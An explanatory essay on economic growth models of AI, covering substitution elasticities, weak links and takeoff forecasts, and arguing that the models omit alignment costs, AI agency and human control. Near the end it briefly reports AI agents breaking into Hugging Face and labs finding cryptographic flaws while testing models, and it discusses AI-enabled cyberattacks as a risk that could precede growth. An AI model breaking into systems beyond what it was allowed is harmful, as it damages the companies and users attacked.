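# What formal growth models of AI leave out that matters for safety

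## What is a growth model of AI, and what does it leave to assumption?

A growth model is a set of equations that describes how inputs such as labour, machines and ideas produce output, and how each grows over time. Economists have used such models since the middle of the twentieth century to explain why some countries grow rich and why growth in the richest has stayed so steady. In the past decade they have added artificial intelligence to the equations, sometimes as a kind of machine and sometimes as a kind of worker, to ask how much it might speed up economic growth or research.

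People who work on AI safety read the results of growth models to learn how much warning there would be before AI systems became far more capable, and whether people would still be in charge afterwards. In *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, say they model AI research because the capability of future systems is one input to assessing their risk. Whether growth models are suitable for this depends on what economists put into them.

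### Production functions and the elasticity of substitution

Every growth model contains a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Suppose a small economy has 100 units of capital (machines, buildings, computers) and 100 units of labour, and that

Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where Y is output, K capital and L labour. Output is then 100. If the workforce doubles and the machines stay as they were, output rises to 159, because more hands share the same equipment. Doubling the machines alone gives 126, and doubling both gives 200. The exponents also fix the division of income: in a competitive market workers receive two thirds of output and the owners of capital one third, which is roughly the split that rich countries have long had.

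Economists call this form Cobb–Douglas. In the draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham uses it to model the effect of adding 100 million AI workers, each able to do anything a person can, whose number doubles every year. If that roughly doubles the American workforce annually, the extra labour alone raises output by 59% a year, and new machines soon add to that. The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that an AI worker can replace any human worker.

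The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily one input can replace another. Trammell and Korinek's survey *Economic growth under transformative AI* (2020) defines it as the percentage by which buyers raise the relative quantity of an input when it becomes 1% cheaper relative to another. Left and right shoes have a σ of zero, because people buy them in equal numbers whatever their relative price. Factory-made and handmade goods have a high σ, and people moved their spending towards factory goods as factories spread. In a Cobb–Douglas function, σ is always 1.

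A constant-elasticity (CES) function lets the modeller choose σ. For a job with two equally important tasks, the case in *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025), the formula is

Y = (½X₁^ρ + ½X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Suppose the tasks are writing software and checking it, and one unit of each gives an output of 1. AI then raises the amount of writing to 100 units, and later to 10,000, while checking stays at one unit.

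| σ | Output when writing rises 100-fold | Output when writing rises 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (shoes) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |
| infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | 5,000.5 |

When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling that more writing cannot raise. At exactly 1 there is no ceiling, but each further gain takes a much larger increase in the plentiful input. Above 1, the plentiful input can produce some output by itself, even if nobody checks anything. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls the tasks in the first case weak links, meaning that they still limit output after the tasks around them have become cheap. When σ is below 1, an input that becomes abundant also earns a shrinking share of income, and spending shifts to whatever remains scarce.

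But the ceiling on output varies widely for values of σ below 1. In the two-task example, output can grow by at most a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 2 when σ is 0.5, 16 when it is 0.8 and 512 when it is 0.9. An economy with a σ of 0.9 is bottlenecked in principle, but it could still change radically before anyone noticed the bottleneck.

### Three families of model

In task-based models, producing output requires many tasks, and automation moves tasks from people to machines. The modeller supplies the number of workers, the stock of machines, the share of tasks that machines can do and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ), and the model calculates GDP, wages and labour's share of income. A machine can completely replace a person within a task, but different tasks usually complement each other. Economists built these models to explain how growth and the labour share could stay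 so stable through two centuries of automation, and Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) extended them to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. More recently, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets σ at 0.5 and finds that AI could make American GDP 1.6% to 32% higher in 2030 than it would otherwise be, depending on how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms adopt it and how much it improves each task.

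In a semi-endogenous growth model, research produces ideas, which get harder to find, so steady progress needs ever more research effort. In models of AI, that effort comes from human researchers, AI systems that do research, and research compute, the computing power used to run experiments. The central question is whether AI progress can drive further AI progress. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use three separate production functions: human labour and AI capability produce better algorithms; better algorithms and training compute produce more capable AI; and capable AI raises economic output. They then look for conditions under which AI progress would keep speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips.

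Forecasters built compute-centred takeoff models to predict when AI would reach given capabilities. The best known are Tom Davidson's 2023 framework and the GATE model, published by Ege Erdil and colleagues in 2025. Their inputs include investment in chips, the efficiency of hardware and algorithms, and a guess at how much computing power is needed to train AI that can do a given share of human work. They produce a timeline that also shows the takeoff speed, which is how long AI takes to go from roughly human level in research to far beyond it. These models take their tasks from the first family and their research equations from the second, so they share the assumptions of both.

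### GDP, capability and control

Discussions of fast AI progress often conflate GDP, AI capability and human control. GDP is the market value of what an economy produces. AI capability is what AI systems can do, which researchers track with composite benchmark scores or with the length of the tasks a system can finish. Human control is people's continuing ability to direct, correct or stop AI systems and to decide how resources are used.

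AI progress and GDP growth can each accelerate without the other. Cunningham and colleagues divide capability into a narrow kind, useful for improving algorithms, and a broad kind that raises economic output. Only the narrow kind is part of the loop in which AI improves AI, so algorithms could advance faster and faster while GDP barely moved. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, the later and more technical version of their survey, describe the reverse. Suppose robots can do all human work but cost too much, and neither their abilities nor their cost ever improves. Ordinary technical progress raises wages until robots are cheaper than workers, and growth then accelerates even though the robots are no better.

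Standard growth models have equations for both of these outcomes but not for control. Trammell and Korinek's summary table of long-run scenarios has columns for growth, the labour share and wages. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, even lets computing power do all economically valuable work, and derives what happens to growth and wages. Korinek and colleagues explicitly omit catastrophic risks and political economy. Cunningham and colleagues discuss misaligned AI and the concentration of power at the end of their paper, but don't include them in their equations.

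People usually fill this gap with a proxy. Trammell and Korinek observe that both sides of the argument about AI risk use AI's capacity to raise growth as a proxy for its capacity to do damage. They find this reasonable, since systems able to transform an economy could probably also harm it. But they also point out that automated software research might accelerate without showing up in conventional economic indicators. In that case, the proxy would give no warning when people most needed one.

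A smaller body of work does include danger in its models. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) separates this work from the main growth literature, citing Charles Jones on the trade-off between growth and existential risk, and Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman on how fast to adopt a technology with uncertain harms. Even a probability of catastrophe does not measure whether people keep control, since they could lose the power to decide and still live comfortably.

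### Where the assumptions sit

Three assumptions stand between the models' results and any conclusion about safety. They concern substitutability, the cost of alignment, and agency.

The assumption about substitutability is explicit, because the modeller has to choose a value for σ. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) combines human and AI cognitive work in a CES function with an exponent ω, which corresponds to ρ above. When ω is negative, people use AI as a tool and some human input remains essential; when it is positive, AI can do every essential task alone. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to estimate the σ between research compute and cognitive labour, which governs whether a large number of AI researchers would be held up waiting for experiments. Economists debate these values publicly, and *Why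 Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to their views on weak links.

Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people responsible for it intend. The alignment cost is the money, computing power, time or performance given up to make AI safe enough to rely on. In a standard research equation, all research effort R goes into better algorithms. A modeller could include safety by setting aside a share s of that effort, which would leave (1 − s)R for algorithms. Most models omit s, which is equivalent to setting it to zero. They also omit a loss in the production of goods, because a system that people must supervise, or hold back until they have tested it, produces less than its capability would allow. A modeller could account for part of this loss by assuming slower adoption, but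 the delay would then be set outside the model and would be the same for a harmless system as for a dangerous one.

Agency is the capacity of an AI system to choose actions in pursuit of aims that may differ from its owner's. The task-based equations include no such actor. They treat AI as part of capital, K, which firms assign to whichever tasks it does most cheaply. Firms seek profit and households have preferences, but capital has no aims, so it never resists its assignment or uses resources for its own ends. Aghion and colleagues quote a definition of AI as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", but then model it as the latest form of automation. Relabelling AI as labour, as Cunningham does, does not add agency. Human workers in a growth model belong to households that earn, save and spend, while the AI workers add to output but have no preferences. An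 economics professor, commenting on Steven Byrnes's essay *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, complained that colleagues tacitly assume AI will remain "a tool in people's hands".

### When simplification is a fair defence

Economists reasonably defend leaving things out of a model, because a model is useful when it isolates one mechanism, and one that included everything would be as hard to understand as the world. *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (Solow, 1956), the paper behind much of modern growth theory, begins, "All theory depends on assumptions which are not quite true." Solow considered a simplification harmless if relaxing it hardly changes the results. He called an assumption "crucial" if the results do depend on it, and asked that crucial assumptions be reasonably realistic.

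Solow's own target was a crucial assumption about σ. An earlier model by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar implied that a growing economy balances on a knife-edge between mounting unemployment and prolonged inflation. Solow traced this to the assumption that production uses capital and labour in fixed proportions (σ = 0). When he let one replace the other, the economy could settle into steady growth. The same parameter is crucial for AI. In World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, automating 13% of tasks is enough for growth to explode, but the column notes that this figure depends on assuming Cobb–Douglas. With bottlenecks, the growth that AI brings would trail off.

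A footnote in Solow's paper adds that the same omission can be trivial for one question and fatal for another. Transport costs were negligible in David Ricardo's theory of trade but vital to Johann Heinrich von Thünen, who studied how land use varies with distance from a town. Assuming that alignment costs nothing may likewise do little harm in a forecast of office workers' wages under modest change. The assumption is much harder to defend when someone uses a related model to judge how long people would have to catch and correct a dangerous system. A model whose machines have no aims also cannot be used to predict whether machines will stay under control.

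The defence is also weaker when the omitted force and the modelled one affect each other. Cunningham and colleagues note that a sudden rise in capability would leave less time to put safeguards in place, so the danger depends on the speed of progress, which the model computes. Developers or governments may also slow down because of the danger, which would change that speed. A result from modelling one mechanism alone may therefore not hold once the other is included.

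A scenario in Korinek and colleagues' model consists of five paths that describe AI in production and two frictions in the labour market. A reader can change any of the seven to see what follows, but none of them represents the cost of making AI safe or the aims an AI system might have. Ordinary sensitivity testing therefore will not expose these omissions.

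## Why do task-based models predict modest growth even from very capable AI?

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, rather than about how fast AI would improve. Task-based models explain how someone can believe that AI will soon write all software and still forecast growth of 2 or 3% a year.

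Much of the later work builds on Aghion, Jones and Jones's version of the task-based model. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, a task that machines make cheaper takes up a shrinking share of total costs. Suppose a task accounts for 10% of costs, σ is 0.5, and AI makes the task 100 times cheaper. Its share drops to about 1%, and the next hundredfold improvement applies only to that 1%. The tasks that people still do increasingly limit growth in the whole economy, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

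Something like this has already happened with computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but Jones and Tonetti show that the share of American business income paid to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

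### What free tasks are worth

How much would the economy gain if AI did some tasks for nothing? Let s be the share of all costs that those tasks account for today. In a CES economy, the cost of producing one unit of output is

P = [(1 − s) × a^(1−σ) + s × b^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

where b is the cost of the tasks that AI takes over and a the cost of all the others. Set both to 1 today, so that P is also 1. If b falls to zero, the second term disappears, because 1 − σ is positive, and P becomes (1 − s)^(1/(1−σ)). The same inputs now produce 1/P times as much as before, so output grows by a factor of

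(1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)).

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is −2. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so making it free would multiply output by 1/0.98², a gain of about 4%. If tasks that make up half of all costs became free, output would quadruple.

Jones and Tonetti do the same exercise and get smaller gains, because their exponent is −σ/(1−σ). With σ at 0.5, making software free raises output by 2%, and making half the economy free only doubles it. Their exponent differs because they leave the inputs to all other tasks unchanged, as if the people and machines that used to do the free tasks sat idle. In the formula above, those people and machines move to the remaining tasks, which multiplies output by a further 1/(1 − s).

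| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.3, freed inputs idle | σ = 0.3, freed inputs move | σ = 0.5, freed inputs idle | σ = 0.5, freed inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 33% | 1.19 | 1.78 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2.69 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 72 | 20 | 400 |

Some of the best-known small estimates depend on the assumption that displaced workers stay idle. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. The formula with idle inputs gives the same figure when σ is 0.2. If the displaced workers all found equally productive work in the remaining tasks, output would rise by a factor of 2.4. Spread over twenty years, the first gain adds less than one percentage point a year to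 growth and the second more than four. The actual gain is presumably between the two and moves towards the larger over time, because a software engineer can't become an electrician in a month but a generation of students can choose different careers.

### Automation and growth since 1950

Most of Jones and Tonetti's paper is about the past. In their model a firm hands a task to a machine at the moment when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine goes on improving and the worker hardly does. They use this to split up growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain:

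TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else that raises productivity generally. For American private business between 1950 and 2023, TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital's share averaged 35%. Jones and Tonetti estimate the baseline at no more than −0.1% a year and find that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, so nearly all the growth came from machines.

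They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving at the same rate but had never taken on a task they did not already do in 1950. At least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared. Capital's share of income, which was 35% in 1950, would have fallen to almost nothing by 2023 instead of rising to 42%. Agriculture would have lost 28% of its TFP growth. In the industries where the data only allow the set of tasks to be frozen from 1987, the loss ranges from 20% in computers to 57% in motor vehicles.

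The 87% estimate is fragile because it depends on a rough measure of past automation and on the choice of σ. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far each had been automated by each decade. The resulting automated share was a third in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half the estimated pace, the machines' lead shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1 and the result nearly disappears. Setting σ to 0.1 lowers the lost growth to 57%, and setting it to 0.5 raises it to 134%, which would mean that productivity fell.

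The qualitative lesson holds up better, and it is less reassuring than the paper's title, in which weak links "tame" the explosion. If most past growth came from moving machines on to new tasks, then AI's effect on growth depends on how quickly it spreads to tasks that machines could not do before. Spreadsheets and search engines, which economists cite as technologies that left growth at 2%, became superb at a limited set of tasks.

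### The simulated future

Jones and Tonetti project future growth by simulating a feedback loop. Output funds research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines faster than they improve people. Firms therefore automate more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. In this simulation, displaced workers do move to the remaining tasks. Ideas get harder to find, as in the semi-endogenous models, and σ is 0.3.

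The model's growth forecast depends heavily on how fast machines improve. If machines across the economy keep improving as they have in private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than on the old trend. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless humans always do some of the tasks, the equations then break down shortly before 2060, when income becomes infinite. In slides for a talk in May 2026, Jones showed revised simulations in which growth in the faster case is higher still, reaching 13%.

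For each speed there are three endings: people keep 3% of tasks for ever, machines take over every task by some date, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The first eventually leads to growth of about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve, and the second leads to an explosion. But in the slower simulation, nobody could tell from the next 75 years of growth data which ending the economy was heading for.

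Whether the third ending explodes depends on Φ, the strength of the loop from ideas through automation and back to ideas. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. The slower simulation has a Φ of 0.95, so it settles down in the end, though at a startling 19% a year. The faster one has a Φ of 2.06. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation:

Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth rate

In the slower case, Φ is (0.5% + 1.7%/0.7)/3%, or roughly 1. With σ at 0.5, the value that Korinek and colleagues use, Φ rises to 1.3, which implies explosive growth. Even then, a rough formula in Jones and Tonetti's appendix puts the explosion more than 150 years away if growth starts at 2%. The long-run outcome is therefore sensitive to σ within the range that economists consider plausible. The slow start is much less sensitive to σ because it comes mainly from assuming that automation begins at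 its historical pace.

Jones and Tonetti argue that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, can be no higher than the elasticity between capital and labour, because the capital–labour elasticity also includes the switching of tasks from people to machines. A survey of many estimates puts the capital–labour elasticity at 0.3, and two recent studies put it at 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Korinek and colleagues note that direct estimates of σ range from below 1 to above 1. If σ were above 1, no task would be a weak link that limits total output.

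This slowness does not apply to AI's abilities, and Jones adds that weak links that delay AI's benefits may even speed up its risks.

### From a tenth of a point to a yearly doubling

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives a low-end estimate that AI will raise TFP growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over a decade. It multiplies the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and got 0.7 points, a difference that MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* attributes to their different inputs. Estimates of this kind are based on the AI of their day and a guess at how widely firms will adopt it, so they can't show what happens when AI can do most cognitive work.

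In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP growth reaches 15% a year. Their model is task-based and includes weak links, so weak links alone do not guarantee modest growth. Growth stays low in their modest scenario because AI takes on few tasks and firms adopt it slowly. The model leaves out robots, and automated research adds little to output by 2030 because physical tasks still hold research back.

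Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4 to 5% is a more reasonable baseline. They think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, and they concede that an ordinary textbook growth model with innocent-looking parameters produces an economic explosion. But they argue that such an explosion needs five things at once: fast automation across the whole economy, continued high spending on whatever gets automated, buyers for the output and firms willing to invest, no AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy a lot of value, and technology that improves explosively because AI automates research. They have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They calculate that growth of 4.7% a year would make people twice as rich in fifteen years,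 while 16.6% would make them ten times as rich.

Requiring all five conditions to hold makes the case for modest growth look stronger than it is, because the conditions are not independent. Automated research would help to automate the rest of the economy, and fast automation would make investment attractive. But over 10 to 15 years the case depends mostly on the first condition, and history supports the modest prediction on that point.

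Restrepo removes the human weak links by assumption. AI can do any work given enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit. Some work is a bottleneck, in the sense that output cannot keep growing unless there is more of it or its value rises without limit; Restrepo suggests energy production, logistics and science. Other work is accessory, such as fine dining or the arts, and can stay fixed without becoming ever more expensive. Suppose people kept one bottleneck task to themselves while computers did everything else. Everything else would expand, that one task would not, and the value of doing more of it would climb until it paid to put computers on it. So computers end up doing all bottleneck work, at least alongside people, and output becomes

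Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is total computing power, H is the computing power that human work is worth, and A converts computing power into output. H stays fixed while Q grows, so output eventually grows exactly as fast as computing power does. There is no infinite explosion here, even when AI does the science. But Restrepo takes the growth of Q as given, and somebody has to build the chips.

In the full-automation case that Trammell and Korinek survey, machines build the machines, so output is proportional to capital: Y = B × K, where B is output per unit of capital. If the economy reinvests a share v of its output and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year, it grows at v × B − δ, so any improvement in B raises the growth rate. To illustrate, in Jones and Tonetti's calibration, output is 0.4 times the capital stock and 5% of capital wears out each year. Reinvesting 20% of output then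 gives growth of 3%, while reinvesting 80% gives 27%, which doubles the economy in about three years. No economy reinvests 80% today because there wouldn't be enough workers to staff the new factories.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses real industrial data to estimate how fast an economy with AGI could grow. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and Binder argues that such AI could also run robots. He takes the American government's input–output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and replaces workers with robots and chips. He then uses a method developed by John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which this economy could expand. He finds that physical output could double roughly every year with no new technology. Construction delays lengthen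 the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. If people consumed half of the output instead of reinvesting nearly all of it, the economy would double every 20 months.

The yearly doubling applies to an economy that is already automated. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects overall production to take several years to double, because there are few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

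Binder deliberately doesn't forecast GDP, because the prices of machine-made goods would collapse. Statisticians weight growth in each good's output by its share of spending, so if manufactured goods fell to 5% of spending, doubling their output would add only about 5% to GDP. Physical production could therefore grow very rapidly while GDP growth stayed in single digits, and Moll and Imas might win their bet even if Binder was right about factory output.

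### Does any essential task stay human, and for how long?

Some of the spread in predictions arises because they use different measures and dates. Most of the rest depends on whether people must still do some essential task, and for how long. Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation starts by automating 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, automating half of them takes about 40 years. By contrast, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts general-purpose robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30% by 2040. The post argues that σ no longer matters much once the weak links are not human labour.

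In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), the share of tasks done by people shrinks ever more slowly, yet growth still explodes once capital accumulates. Growth has a permanent ceiling only if that share settles at a fixed level above zero, as in the scenario where people keep 3% of tasks.

Jones and Tonetti think some tasks will likely stay human for several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building. The best evidence for this is the record of earlier predictions about automation. Jones points out that self-driving cars have taken more than twenty years since the DARPA race of 2005. He also notes that radiologists, who do more than read scans, are more numerous and better paid today than in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them.

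But those were narrow systems, each built for one task. Binder observes that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, so machinery has long been able to do skilled physical work when something competent controls it. The model also doesn't let research focus on the weak links. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* objects that a single stock of ideas improves all machines together in the model, whereas in practice research would shift towards a bottleneck as its price rose. That seems right, and it makes technical difficulty a reason to expect years or decades of delay but a poor reason to expect a permanent limit.

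Some work may stay human because customers want a person to do it. In Imas's *What will be scarce?*, spending moves towards a "relational sector" where the person who provides a service is part of what people pay for, much as workers once moved from farms to factories. Restrepo replies that enough computing power can make up for a missing human touch, and asks whether a parent would keep a sick child from a better diagnosis because a machine made it. This is persuasive for medicine, but less so for sport or live concerts, where a better performance by a machine is a different product. Restrepo would call such work accessory, but if people chose to spend an ever larger share of their income on it, it would become a bottleneck on GDP by his own definition. It still wouldn't limit the number of robots or power stations, so a preference for human performers is a decent argument for modest GDP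 growth but not an argument against an industrial explosion.

Land and raw materials can be weak links even if people do none of the work. Conversable Economist notes that AI won't create more land. Binder answers that mining is only about 1% of output, so even much higher extraction costs would do little harm. If production uses inputs in fixed proportions, a tenfold rise in those costs would raise total costs by 9%, which supports his argument for the first few doublings of output. After enough doublings, an input in fixed supply would become the bottleneck, whatever its share of costs today.

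Weak demand may also limit growth. Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) argues that most economic studies of AI look only at supply and few ask what the extra productivity is for. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that large-scale automation raises investment's share of output, so the consumer market shrinks relative to the economy and innovation in AI earns less. This could well slow innovation. The argument is weaker against Binder's calculation, which needs no innovation and in which most output goes into more machines, bought by companies and countries afraid of falling behind one another.

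Governments could also require that people keep doing certain tasks. Binder thinks regulation would slow the explosion but could hardly stop it, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than those that did not. There is much less evidence for this political prediction than for the results based on input–output tables.

Finally, even if one task in 20 does stay human, Binder argues that production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone displaced from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. This agrees with the free-task formula, which gives 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 when σ is zero, the smallest possible gain if everyone moved to the remaining task. If nobody moved, there would be no gain when σ is zero. So the bottleneck depends on retraining as well as on σ. Twenty times as many people could probably learn to supervise a warehouse within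 a few years, but training a surgeon takes far longer.

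## Can AI become dangerous before it makes the economy grow fast?

Slow growth is poor evidence that AI is safe if, as Jones thinks, the weak links that hold back growth could also bring AI's risks forward. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth rises gradually for decades before it takes off. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (Princeton BCF, 2026) summed up a webinar on their paper by saying that explosive growth may come with a 75-year delay, so humanity may have time to deal with AI's existential risks. In slides from the same month, Jones likewise advises using the intervening years to prepare.

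### One task improved, one task broken

The argument is that AI could become dangerous before it speeds up growth because production needs every link in a chain to hold, while an attacker may need to break only one. Jones imagines an AI that is superhuman at software engineering. Even if it made software free, GDP would rise by only a few percent, but a bad actor could use the same AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Jones's essay, quoted by Conversable Economist, illustrates a weak link with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after record cold made its rubber O-rings brittle and a seal leaked, a failure that better engines would not have prevented.

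A CES function can show how lopsided this is. Suppose an economy needs ten equally important tasks and does one unit of each, which gives an output of 1:

Y = (0.1 × X₁^ρ + 0.1 × X₂^ρ + … + 0.1 × X₁₀^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Suppose AI becomes superhuman at software engineering, one of ten tasks, and does 100 times as much of it while the other nine stay unchanged. Now suppose somebody instead uses this skill to sabotage another task, payments, until only a hundredth of the usual payments go through.

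| σ | Output when one task rises 100-fold | Output when one task falls to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.09 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 3.61 | 0.83 |

When tasks complement each other (σ = 0.5), the economy gains 11% from the superhuman task and loses 91% from the broken one. If tasks were easy to substitute (σ = 2), it would gain 261% and lose 17%. So an economist who expects modest growth because tasks complement each other should also expect sabotage to cause large losses.

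The table overstates the damage in two ways. First, it leaves everyone in their old jobs, whereas people would rush to repair the payment system or find a way around it. If workers and equipment could move freely between tasks, the loss at σ = 0.5 would shrink from 91% to 72%, and the gain would rise from 11% to 21%. But an attack takes effect faster than people can change jobs, so the 91% figure is probably closer for the first few days. Second, the table leaves out how long each effect lasts. Losing 91% of output for a week reduces the year's output by less than 2%, while the gain from a better way of writing software lasts. An attack becomes a catastrophe only if it kills people, does lasting damage or hits many links at once.

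### Why AI can improve without output following

The asymmetry would matter less if AI improved at everything together, because a system able to break into a bank would then also be running warehouses and hospitals, and the effect would be visible in GDP. But in the model by Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms raise both narrow capability (C₁) and broad capability (C₂), and only narrow capability helps find the next improvement.

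Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a system of given ability, and let Ȧ be the rate at which A improves. Write ε(Y, X) for the elasticity of Y with respect to X, the percentage by which Y rises when X rises by 1%. Algorithms then keep speeding up, with no growth in outside inputs, if

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C₁) × ε(C₁, A) > 1.

The first term is the effect of past progress on the pace of discovery, and it is usually well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. The second is the loop in which better algorithms make AI better at research and better research improves algorithms. C₂ does not appear at all. For broad capability to keep speeding up as well, the condition is

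ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C₁) × ε(C₁, A) + d log ε(C₂, A)/d log A > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues call the extra term a superelasticity. It measures how the passthrough from algorithms to broad capability changes as algorithms improve. The term is zero if a 1% improvement in algorithms always raises broad capability by the same percentage. It is negative if later improvements help less, perhaps because there is too little data about messy practical work.

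Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.2. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency then makes algorithms improve about 15% faster. If the superelasticity is −0.5, the total for broad capability is 0.7, and each doubling makes broad capability grow about 19% more slowly. After ten doublings, algorithms are improving four times as fast as at the start, but broad capability is growing an eighth as fast, so someone watching the economy would conclude that AI progress was slowing.

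GDP also depends on the passthrough from broad capability to output, and weak links are a reason to expect this passthrough to fall too. In the ten-task economy with σ at 0.5, the first 1% improvement in software raises output by 0.1%. Once software is 100 times as plentiful, another 1% improvement raises output by only about 0.001%.

Nobody has measured how negative the superelasticity is. Cunningham and colleagues put it close to zero for AI capability as a whole, but they infer this from a composite of benchmark scores, and benchmarks mostly contain tasks with checkable answers. They also call their division between narrow and broad "a strong simplification", since building a system to optimise benchmarks might lead by chance to a way of learning that helps everywhere. Still, they think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term, and they expect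 this in software, mathematics and other work where a computer can check the result.

The model's equations contain no term for danger. But breaking into a computer is this kind of work, because an attack either succeeds or fails and the attacker can try again. It seems reasonable to add an arrow to the model's diagram from narrow capability to harm. The risk of cyberattack would then rise with C₁, before C₂ had risen enough to lift GDP.

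### What the economy and the laboratories showed in late 2026

Evidence up to late 2026 suggests that AI has had only a small effect on the economy. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimates that by the third quarter of the year, building data centres had raised the level of American GDP by a total of about 0.3%, which is not the same as adding 0.3% to growth each year. He used the Federal Reserve's main forecasting model to estimate the effect of the spending. Investment in data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but he assumes that 75% of it went on imports, which add nothing to American output. Including the accompanying stock market boom raises the estimate to 0.6%. He warns that this is one model and "not the definitive truth".

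Furman's simulation counts what companies spend on AI but not what the AI does, so data centers would contribute just as much if their computers produced nothing useful. Productivity is a better sign of whether AI is doing useful work, and Furman finds only effects that are "debatable and not large" there. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper that uses evidence up to about June. They think the recent pickup in productivity growth probably has causes older than generative AI, and they find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over three years.

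Measures of capability moved much faster. *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones 2026), the Chinese translation of the journal version of Jones's essay, cites METR's estimates of the longest software project that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. That length rose from 11 minutes in June 2024 to 12 hours in mid-2026, about 65-fold in two years. (Jones finished the essay before taking leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic.) In July, OpenAI's agents also broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which showed that AI agents could attack real companies.

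Then, on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they had always been there. The companies told the American government first and are withholding their methods. They say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards, which rely on different mathematics to withstand quantum computers.

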